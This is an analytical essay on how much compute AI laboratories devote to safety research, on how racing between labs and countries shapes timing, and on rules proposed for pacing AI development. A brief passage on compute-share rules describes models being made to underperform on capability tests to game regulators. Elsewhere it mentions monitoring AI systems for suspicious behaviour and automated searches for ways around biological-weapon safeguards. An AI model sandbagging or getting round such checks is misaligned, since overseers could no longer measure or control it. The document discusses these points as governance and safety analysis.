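Kahn's $2.4 billion for serving customers is 27 percent of the half-year total reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) also puts the customers' share at less than a third. Kahn's other figure, $9.7 billion for future models, is larger than the whole compute bill, so it must include other costs. The remaining 73 percent is therefore a better guide to the split than the 80 percent that Kahn's two figures imply.

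Some of that 73 percent goes to free users and to the company's own use of its models, so research gets less than the figure suggests. The split also changes quickly. In 2025, at least 62 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, close to the 60 percent for research that Epoch AI had estimated from press reports. OpenAI moved in the other direction, with the share for research and development falling from about three quarters in 2024 to half in 2025.

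Safety research is much harder to find in the accounts. According to Gan, Anthropic plans its "single, fungible pool" of compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The company's one published estimate, based on best-effort labels, is that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. If research takes 73 percent of all compute, safety gets a little over 4 percent of the total. That is close to the 5 percent in Gan's scenario, but one week is limited evidence, and Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of this split.

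### Who should give up the compute

Gan compares the two sources in the takeoff scenario used for learn-then-replay, where full speed means 50 percent of compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. Gan adds a limit on how much customers may lose, which in the main case is 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18-month takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth.

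Services grow with the square root of the compute that provides them, so each extra chip is worth less to customers than the one before. If customers' share falls from 45 percent to *i* and nothing else changes,

share of services lost = 1 − √(*i* ÷ 45%)

A loss of 11.5 percent allows *i* to fall to 35.2 percent. Safety's share can then rise from 5 to 14.8 percent.

Taking compute for safety from capability research delays every later capability, while taking it from customers does not. Each percentage point taken from research delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days. The delay means researchers know more about safety by the time each stronger model arrives, but it also exposes people to each dangerous model for longer. In this scenario the extra knowledge matters more, so a point of safety compute taken from research removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from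 customers.

The delay also makes customers wait longer, both for better models and for the compute that capability research no longer needs once the takeoff period is over. How much they lose from the second wait depends on whether those chips can serve customers. Customers' share jumps from 45 to 95 percent at the end of the period if they can, but stays at 45 percent if the chips are suited only to training.

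| Where one more percentage point for safety comes from | Hazard removed | Cost in services (index units) | Hazard removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if its chips can later serve customers | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they cannot | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Customers are the cheaper source in the first of these cases, and capability research is cheaper in the second. The two are equally good if customers would get 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff period, which Gan calls the funding threshold. It follows from how much customers gain on the day the takeoff period ends:

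gain from finishing = √(customers' share afterwards ÷ customers' share just before) − 1

Customers gain 64 percent if their share of compute rises from 35.2 to 95 percent, and 13 percent if it rises only to 45 percent. The break-even gain is 34.3 percent, which corresponds to a share of 63.5 percent (35.2% × 1.343²). Above that share, customers lose so much from finishing late that they would do better to give up some compute now.

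### What moves the threshold

The threshold is sensitive to several assumptions. If it exceeds the largest share customers could receive, capability research is the cheaper source whatever happens to its chips. If it is below the share customers would have without any extra chips, customers are always the cheaper source.

| Change to the scenario | Funding threshold | Cheaper source of safety compute |
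|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on the chips |
| Capability research takes 65% of compute at full speed | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research takes 35% | 46.6% | Customers |
| Research elasticity of 0.3 instead of 0.5 | 98.2% | Capability research |
| Research elasticity of 1 | 41.1% | Customers |
| Three quarters of safety learning needs no compute, instead of half | 75.2% | Depends on the chips |
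| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% | Capability research |
| Extra services lose value faster (fourth root) | 239.9% | Capability research |

The first two changes matter because they alter how long a cut in research compute delays the frontier. A laboratory that already spends most of its compute on research loses little speed when it gives up one more percentage point. Gan finds that the compute should always come from research when research's share is above 64 percent, and from customers when it is below 42 percent. The length of the takeoff period and the assumed risk at full speed hardly matter.

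By that rule, Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research, because its customers already want more compute than it can sell them and its 73 percent research share is above the 64 percent limit. But if free users and internal use account for more than about nine percentage points of that share, its true research share could be below the limit, and the best source of safety compute would again depend on the chips. OpenAI's even split in 2025 also falls in the range where the best source depends on the chips.

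The value of extra services is more fundamentally uncertain, since the square root is an assumption. Economists have estimated that when the price of running language models falls by 1 percent, use rises by only slightly more than 1 percent in the short run. In this model, that means customers value extra compute very little once they have some. A response of 1.1 percent would raise the threshold to about 60,000 percent, so capability research should pay no matter how useful its chips are. Customers may respond more strongly over a longer period, which would lower the threshold.

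Both the accounts and the price estimates therefore favour slowing research over rationing customers, at least for a laboratory with Anthropic's split. The main reason for doubt is that we don't know how productive safety research is. If its productivity is low enough, slower progress mostly prolongs people's exposure to dangerous models.

### Why safety spending should come early

A laboratory can reduce risk further by choosing when it uses the safety compute. None of the policies in the next table delays capability. Any extra safety compute comes from customers, who lose the same 11.5 percent of services under every policy except full speed.

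| Policy | Safety's share of compute | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve steps | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the twelve-step policy lowers it to 14 percent.

Safety knowledge protects every later model, so what researchers learn at the start reduces nearly all the hazard in the takeoff period. Customers also lose less by giving up a given share of compute early on, when models are weaker and there are fewer chips. By these formulas, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall by at least 10 percent a month as long as neither share is at a limit.

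However, "early" covers most of the 18 months. By Gan's formulas, the two-stage policy cuts safety's share to 5 percent after about 12 months, and the twelve-step policy reaches that level after about 15. At full speed, three quarters of the hazard still falls in the last three months.

This schedule could be wrong if safety research becomes much more productive as models improve. Devoting compute to it later could be better only if its productivity grew more than 3.2-fold over the takeoff period, and even that might not be enough. The case for acting early is also weaker if safety research benefits from the growing stock of chips. In Gan's baseline, progress in safety research depends only on its share of compute, so researchers learn no more from a 5 percent share when the stock has grown eightfold.

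In the main case, timing matters more than where the compute comes from. Replacing a constant share with a twelve-step policy lowers the risk by 6.7 percentage points, and also allowing cuts to capability research lowers it by at most another 0.9. Where the compute comes from matters more if capability research starts with 65 percent of compute and its chips cannot serve customers. Allowing research cuts then lowers the risk by 8.5 points. It also matters more if customers may lose 69.1 percent of services. In that case, with chips that can later serve customers, the best twelve-step policy leaves a 30 percent risk if the compute comes only from customers, compared with 21 percent if some also comes from research.

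Even the best policy in the table leaves a risk of 51 percent, far above the 2 to 9 percent under the learn-then-replay policies that keep both promises. But it also requires giving up much less. It uses none of the lead over rivals and reduces the services customers receive over five years by only about 0.4 percent.

### Promises and practice

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's budget had never come close to 20 percent.

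The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of compute. OpenAI had roughly 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is 20,000, or just over 1 percent of the 1.7 million OpenAI had two years later. Chips that OpenAI had ordered but not installed by July 2023 might raise that share.

Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute is also far below what some researchers have asked for. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Six AI and chip companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord includes commitments to monitor models and have independent auditors assess the controls on them but, as Gan notes, it sets no amount of compute for safety.

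The share of compute devoted to safety research doesn't include everything a company gives up for safety. Anthropic's prospectus also mentions delayed releases and limits on who could use new models at first, both of which cost the company revenue. Mowshowitz thinks the document plays down the company's willingness to bear such costs, perhaps because investors are reading it.

Published research offers another measure. *How much of AI labs research is safety*, a LessWrong post, collects the titles of laboratories' publications and uses a Google model to estimate how likely each is to be about safety. The results can show whether a laboratory's published output is changing, but titles don't show how many chips the work used. Laboratories also publish in different ways, and the post warns against comparing Google DeepMind's index of papers directly with the blog posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's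 websites.

### Telling safety research from capability research

All these measures assume that someone can say which research is for safety, but the same work often serves both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, began partly as alignment research. It then helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. A test for dangerous abilities can likewise show developers which abilities to improve.

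Classifying research as safety or capability work by its intent is also unreliable, because a safety team may discover something that makes the next model stronger. The laboratory then has little reason to relabel the work. A cloud provider can often tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that does not reveal what the training is for.

Compute used to serve customers can also be hard to separate from compute used for research and safety. The AI Futures Project describes how a laboratory could have an outside company generate training data with its model and then send the data back. The chips would count as serving a customer, although the work advanced the laboratory's own research. Safety work can be counted the same way, for example when one model monitors another while it runs.

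Misclassification has a large effect in Gan's model. He asks how much a regulator loses by fixing the compute shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. When safety work does not advance capability, the loss is at most 0.28 percentage points of risk across ten versions of the scenario. If a fifth of safety compute effectively advances capability, the loss rises to as much as 5.9 points in the main case, where freed chips can serve customers. Stronger models then arrive sooner and customers lose less, so the regulator could have given safety research more compute. In this exercise, the regulator could avoid the whole 5.9-point loss by finding out whether such spillovers exist, but none of it by finding out whether safety research is unproductive.

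The AI Futures Project suggests avoiding the classification problem by requiring laboratories to publish the code and results of any work they count as safety research. A laboratory that used this compute for capability research would be funding work that all its competitors could use, so it would have little reason to cheat. But some of the most useful safety experiments need the laboratory's newest models and production code, which it would not want to reveal. It might test older systems instead and learn less about the newest ones. The project would therefore let outside auditors approve exceptions, and would start with a share of compute small enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capability research.

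## How rivals change the timing

A laboratory that moves chips from capability research to safety research gives its rivals time to catch up. If it had no rivals, it could keep the chips on safety research for as long as the extra time reduced the danger. Because it does have rivals, it also has to consider what they will do in the meantime, and may launch a system it would rather have delayed.

Suppose launching a powerful AI system today carries a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe that ruins everyone, and another year of safety research would halve that risk. Count a successful launch as 1 and a catastrophe as 0. A developer without rivals gets 0.8 by launching now and 0.9 by waiting, so it waits. But suppose there is a probability *q* that a rival launches first during that year, at today's risk, and the developer values a rival's success half as much as its own. Waiting is then worth

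0.9 × (1 − *q*) + 0.8 × 0.5 × *q* = 0.9 − 0.5*q*

If *q* is above 20 percent, the developer does better to launch now. Its rival can reason the same way, so both rush into a risk that either would have reduced if it had no rival.

Standard investment theory predicts that investors will delay when uncertainty is extreme. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that the United States and China are instead accelerating their AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in global catastrophe. He explains this as a preemption game, in which each side fears that the other will move first. Unlike an investor, who keeps the money by staying out of a bad project, a developer that stays out of the race still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe.

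### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race, which covers only how careful each team will be and leaves out time. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, and at *e* = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

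Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it also adds *ε* to the risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* × *e* ÷ *μ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

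More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger *μ* means more safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

If each team knows its own capability, weak teams cut safety to make up for their weakness. If everyone knows every capability, only the gap between the two best teams matters. The leader chooses *s* = Δ ÷ *e*, where Δ is its lead, because at that level the runner-up no longer gains by being more reckless. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

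| Range of capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

In this model, ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge of them. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but not when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when five teams compete.

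In all three cases, the teams give up safety to improve their chances, but the most capable team still wins and the others finish in the same order as they would have if everyone had taken full precautions.

### Three models from 2026

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm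 whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

More compute per firm always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI safer depends on the same critical number of firms. It does when there are fewer firms than that, because each can put more into both speed and safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are more. Restricting compute could therefore make AGI more dangerous if only a few firms are racing.

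In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) adds competitors to his takeoff scenario to estimate the effect of racing in months. Three laboratories each choose a constant share of compute for capability research and compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Arriving early raises a laboratory's chance of winning, from one third to 55 percent if it is a year ahead of two equal rivals. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

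A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough hazard. With *N* laboratories, the reduction it requires is

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π* = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3% a month

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. A rule that slowed every laboratory equally would be worthwhile for the industry at a reduction of only *r*, or 0.25 percent. A racing laboratory needs a reduction 33 times as large, partly because it counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds, but mainly because each month of delay improves its rivals' odds of winning the prize.

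| Case | Research share of compute | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, if arriving early did not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three under the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three under the best common rule that adds at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
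| One slows to 0.06% alone | 35% at each rival | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |

The second row is an input, because Gan chose *κ* so that three racing laboratories would put half their compute into research. The table therefore cannot show that competition makes real laboratories move at that speed. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a racing laboratory still requires seven times as much hazard reduction as the industry would, but a common rule lowers the risk by only 21 percentage points. Laboratories in the model also earn no income from customers during the takeoff period, which removes one of the main reasons they might move chips out of research.

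When safety research becomes more productive, the laboratories race faster, which cancels roughly 26 to 34 percent of the benefit in most of Gan's cases. For the same reason, he expects the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a rate *β* with its rival's. What happens depends on *λ*, a measure of how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety:

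- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race. Even racing together pays better than pacing together.
- If *λ* is between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last but constant racing cannot, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is a half, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and *λ* is 0.9. Starting level with safety knowledge, each firm earns 0.40 per unit of its initial profit if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced. That loss is enough to keep both firms racing, although each would earn about 16 percent more if both paced.

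### Why the models disagree

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that enough danger makes firms hold back, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find firms racing towards something they expect to be bad for them. The results differ largely because the second model is a contest to be first, in which a firm that slows down may lose the prize for good. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits continuously, so each has future profits to protect and can speed up again after slowing down. Real laboratories face a mix of the two situations, since they earn revenue now but many of them expect the first very powerful system to matter more than anything they sell today.

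The models also seem to give opposite advice about secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot react, so they can use information about rivals only to judge how close the competition is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other, and in the middle range of danger each paces because the other would notice if it sped up. A firm that can hide its progress for *L* months can build a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival responds. If *L* is too long, the firms stop pacing. An outside evaluator working inside the laboratory, as METR did at Anthropic, can shorten that delay. Since laboratories train new models every few months and react to one another, the case for openness seems stronger, except perhaps in a final sprint too short for anyone to respond.

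Gan considers a more extreme kind of openness, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once. No laboratory could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But foreign rivals could read the findings too, and any research a laboratory kept private would restart the race.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are the most hopeful that one firm's restraint will spread. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to going slower makes its rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three laboratories, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what a laboratory keeps without it, and speed up if it is less. His scenario is exactly at that threshold, though rivals do slow down somewhat when the restraint is large.

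### How large the lead is

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese companies use algorithms that American researchers discovered, and they train models on the outputs of stronger ones, which is called distillation. If American companies halted, Chinese companies would gradually run out of things to copy, and their progress would slow.

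Gan expresses this as

months to catch up = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*

where *δ* is the fraction of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is how much faster the follower gains from copying than from its own research at the moment the leader halts. Take a follower that is six months behind, keeps pace with the leader and owes four fifths of its progress to copying. Then *u* is 4 and *δ* is 13 percent, and it catches up in 12 months. With only its own research, at the same speed, it would need 30.

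For both of the AI Futures Project's estimates to be right, copying would have to supply 58 percent of China's progress if the raw lead is eight months and 94 percent if it is four. This range is inferred from two rough judgements. Comparing released models cannot precisely check those judgements, because a laboratory's strongest model may not be public yet.

### Copying, theft and a longer lead

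Distillation needs only a model's outputs, so it can begin as soon as a laboratory releases the model. Theft can happen before release and gives the thief the model itself. According to the AI Futures Project, American companies are far from having security that could withstand a foreign state. If they race to superhuman AI anyway, China might have it almost as soon as they do.

A laboratory could lengthen its lead by slowing down if it uses the time to prevent theft. Suppose a rival would need a year to match the laboratory's next model by itself, but can steal it two months after training finishes. The laboratory's lead is then only two months. If the laboratory delays the model by six months and makes theft impossible in that time, the rival can spend those months on its own version but will still need another six after the model appears, so the lead triples. If security is no better after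 the delay, the laboratory has gained nothing and its rival has had six more months to work.

In Gan's simulation, halving the rate of copying lengthens China's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing China's own research by a quarter, as chip restrictions might, lengthens it to 13.5. Gan does not estimate what either would cost. If the leader used the extra time from less copying for a longer pause, the global risk of catastrophe in the simulation would fall from 29 to 18 percent.

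### Acting alone or acting together

Laboratory leaders mostly talk about slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei called for pacing the frontier in September 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining is a small exception, since Anthropic did not wait for anyone else.

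Critics reply that government intervention might mainly protect incumbents. Bueno de Mesquita offers a less cynical reading, in which even a self-interested firm may want industry-wide rules because they let it be careful without falling behind.

In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, if one laboratory alone slows to the pace of the common rule, the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is a large reduction, but only 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The laboratory's chance of winning the prize also falls, from a third to about 1 percent, and it could improve its position at any time by speeding up again. A voluntary pledge to slow down that much is therefore unlikely to last.

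A country has a better case for slowing down alone than a single laboratory does, because it can bind all its laboratories at once. The AI Futures Project gives several reasons for the United States to do so. China might follow because it also wants AI development to be safe. American regulators would gain experience that a later international agreement could use. The United States could also speed up again if it had to.

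Gan's simulation of two countries supports this for about a year. (The figures count a catastrophe in either country.)

| What the countries do | Risk if the danger ends when the first country finishes the takeoff period | Risk if it continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months and do safety research | 27% | – |
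| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

In the first column, a year's pause by the leader alone is nearly as good as a year's pause by both. An agreement mainly helps by allowing a longer pause, because a leader that waits more than 12 months on its own loses its lead. The second column is far less encouraging, because a careful leader does little good if a careless follower then goes through the same dangerous stage. The case for acting alone therefore relies heavily on the leader being able to make the follower's AI safe or stop it.

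A foreign rival also limits how slow a domestic rule can be. Under the 69-month common rule, the follower would overtake the leader after about 13.6 months. Rules that slow the leader mostly at the end can raise global risk. In one of Gan's cases, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because the follower catches up just when models are most dangerous.

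### How long an agreement between countries can hold

Two governments will agree to pause only if they fear catastrophe enough, relative to losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a frontrunner that pauses because it fears catastrophe and is confident of winning. If both states fear the other's victory more than catastrophe, they race even when they expect the race to end in catastrophe. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think fear of a rival's victory is a poor reason to race, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage, and a country worried about its rival gaining one has just as much reason to seek an agreement that stops both.

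Even if two governments want an agreement, each has to trust the other to keep it. In Gan's example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and goes undetected, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race.

Suppose inspectors detect secret development at a rate of *m* per month. If they find it in time, the other country resumes its own development and the cheat gets only 1.0. "In time" means within *w* months, before the cheat overtakes the frontier at which both countries stopped. Cheating does not pay if

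*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ *w* = 0.383 ÷ *w*

Monitoring at rate *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Cooperation raises it by only 1.5, so neither country will accept a monitoring rate above 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056. The agreement can therefore hold only if *w* is at least 6.9 months.

At the start of the pause, *w* is 12 months, the time the follower needs to catch up. Because compute keeps growing, *w* shrinks to 8.6 months after a year of pausing and 5.7 after two. It falls below 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause, although the capability gap between the countries has not changed. After that, the burden of monitoring strictly enough to deter cheating outweighs the benefit of cooperation.

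| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Both countries commit to the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

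The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, much longer than any of these. But Gan's payoffs are arbitrary, so the direction of each change is more informative than the dates. Cheaper monitoring matters most between countries with similar compute. Halving its cost makes an agreement possible in the last row, where one could not start before.

In this model, monitoring can also deter cheating without catching most of it. Cheating becomes unprofitable once inspectors have a 32 percent chance of catching a secret programme in time, so a government that cheated anyway would usually succeed. A government that regarded even one such success as intolerable would want far stricter monitoring, and the other side might refuse to pay for it.

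A threat to resume development must also be believable. If a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, as in the takeoff scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than join one, even after it catches its rival cheating. The follower knows this, so the threat does not deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat more believable. With the takeoff scenario's risks, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, and the countries would need some other reason to keep it for the first six months.

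The follower's temptation to cheat also depends on what it could do with a temporary lead. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes the takeoff period first after it resumes. The follower therefore gains little by cheating if finishing first is all that matters, but the shrinking window is a danger if the follower could use a brief lead to win a military or political advantage.

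## Safety margins and the rules proposed for slowing down

Rivals limit how long a developer can wait, so it matters which part of development a delay covers. Most proposals for slowing down aim to preserve a safety margin, the distance between what a developer's capacity would let it build and what it knows its safeguards can handle. Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three abilities that safe development needs in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*: making new capabilities safe, judging how risky they are, and holding them back when necessary. A developer needs to judge risk to know how large its margin is, and to hold capabilities back to stop the margin from shrinking.

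### Tests tied to compute

The first company policies measured the margin in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing in a training run with the efficiency of the methods. Anthropic promised in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run, and at least every three months. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for tests after every doubling. Google DeepMind aimed in its May 2024 framework to test after every sixfold increase.

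Anthropic also added a buffer: it wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. Since effective compute could grow fourfold between tests, this left a margin of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. If effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, as Epoch AI's estimates imply, a fourfold increase takes 6.3 months and the margin lasts another 1.8 months. If methods improve two to three times as fast, as Cotra estimates for Anthropic, the fourfold increase takes about four months and the margin lasts little more than one month. Tests tied to compute, unlike those tied to the calendar, therefore become more frequent when progress speeds up.

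The weakness is that someone has to measure effective compute. Measuring it became harder as laboratories relied more on reinforcement learning, because a developer that counted mainly pretraining compute could miss large gains.

### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic now relies more on risk reports, outside reviews and safety goals with target dates. It also has a threshold for the speed of progress, which it meets if it sees AI double that speed, or expects it to. A model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold, but Anthropic does not think it is close to having one.

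Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how Anthropic's account changed over two weeks in its stock-market filings. On October 26, 2026, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it admitted that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it declared the threshold met based on expected progress. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's expected rate of progress.

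A threshold based on forecasts can give earlier warning than one based on benchmarks, which show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders cannot check forecasts they have not seen, and Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company said it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. For this stage, it plans to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic alignment tests. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had already met a related goal in October, nearly three months early, by completing an automated system for finding ways around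 its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic's policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### Four rules a government could impose

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways to pace American companies. It called them tentative, having spent less than a week on them. It suggested starting with the simplest and moving towards rules that work better but are harder to carry out, though it would adopt only one of the second and third.

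The simplest proposed rule is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. A government could impose one by requiring companies to use all their compute for outside customers. Auditors would then need to check only the share of compute that serves those customers. The AI Futures Project thinks interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the pause if penalties were harsh, but would prefer auditors with extensive access inside the companies. During the pause, companies could still make their existing models cheaper to run and prepare data for later training. Letting them do safety research would be desirable, but auditors would then have to distinguish it from capability research. A pause adds time at whatever capability level the frontier has reached when it begins, so its value depends heavily on when it starts.

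#### Minimum shares of compute

Under the second rule, a company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Auditors inside the company would check these percentages, and officials would adjust them according to how fast capability was advancing. The company would also have to promise not to train on its customers' data or buy data generated by outside AI models.

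A company could try to game the adjustments by making its models underperform on capability tests. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to be able to detect this, for example by training the models a little on AI research tasks to reveal hidden abilities.

A harder problem is that a fixed share adds most of its time early in the takeoff period. The project assumes that some safety research would also advance capability, which raises the effective research share from 5 to 10 percent. In Gan's scenario, a constant 10 percent share lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 28. Less than one of the ten extra months falls in the upper half of the capability range, where models are most dangerous.

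*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later paper by two members of the project, explains how to check a limit of this kind. A company would log every job on its chips, convert the chip hours to a common unit and classify each job. An independent auditor would verify the published totals. Any work that improves capability would count as capability research, even if it also improved safety. The plan brings back the classification problem that the August proposal tried to avoid by requiring companies to publish their safety research.

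#### A delay before new models do AI research

The third rule would let a company use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. A model's age is easy to check, but auditors would also have to inspect what newer models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would be useful, but companies could exploit them.

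This rule slows progress more when capability is advancing faster. If the best model gains 14 points a year on a capability index, a model nine months old is about 10 points behind. If it gains 29 points a year, as Anthropic's models recently did on the company's own index, the older model is about 22 points behind. Compared with fixed compute shares, the rule therefore gives less extra time at low capability levels and more at high ones. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development may find the rule easier to accept, because they would expect it to change little.

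Companies would probably release new models to the public before using them for their own research, which would give society more warning. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes requiring that a model be in public use for at least 90 days before it can help build its successor. This rule would expose problems sooner, but it could also pressure a company to release a model that it would rather keep internal while it improves the safeguards.

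#### A monthly limit on risk

The fourth rule would limit the danger directly. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require it to stay below a limit such as 1 percent a month.

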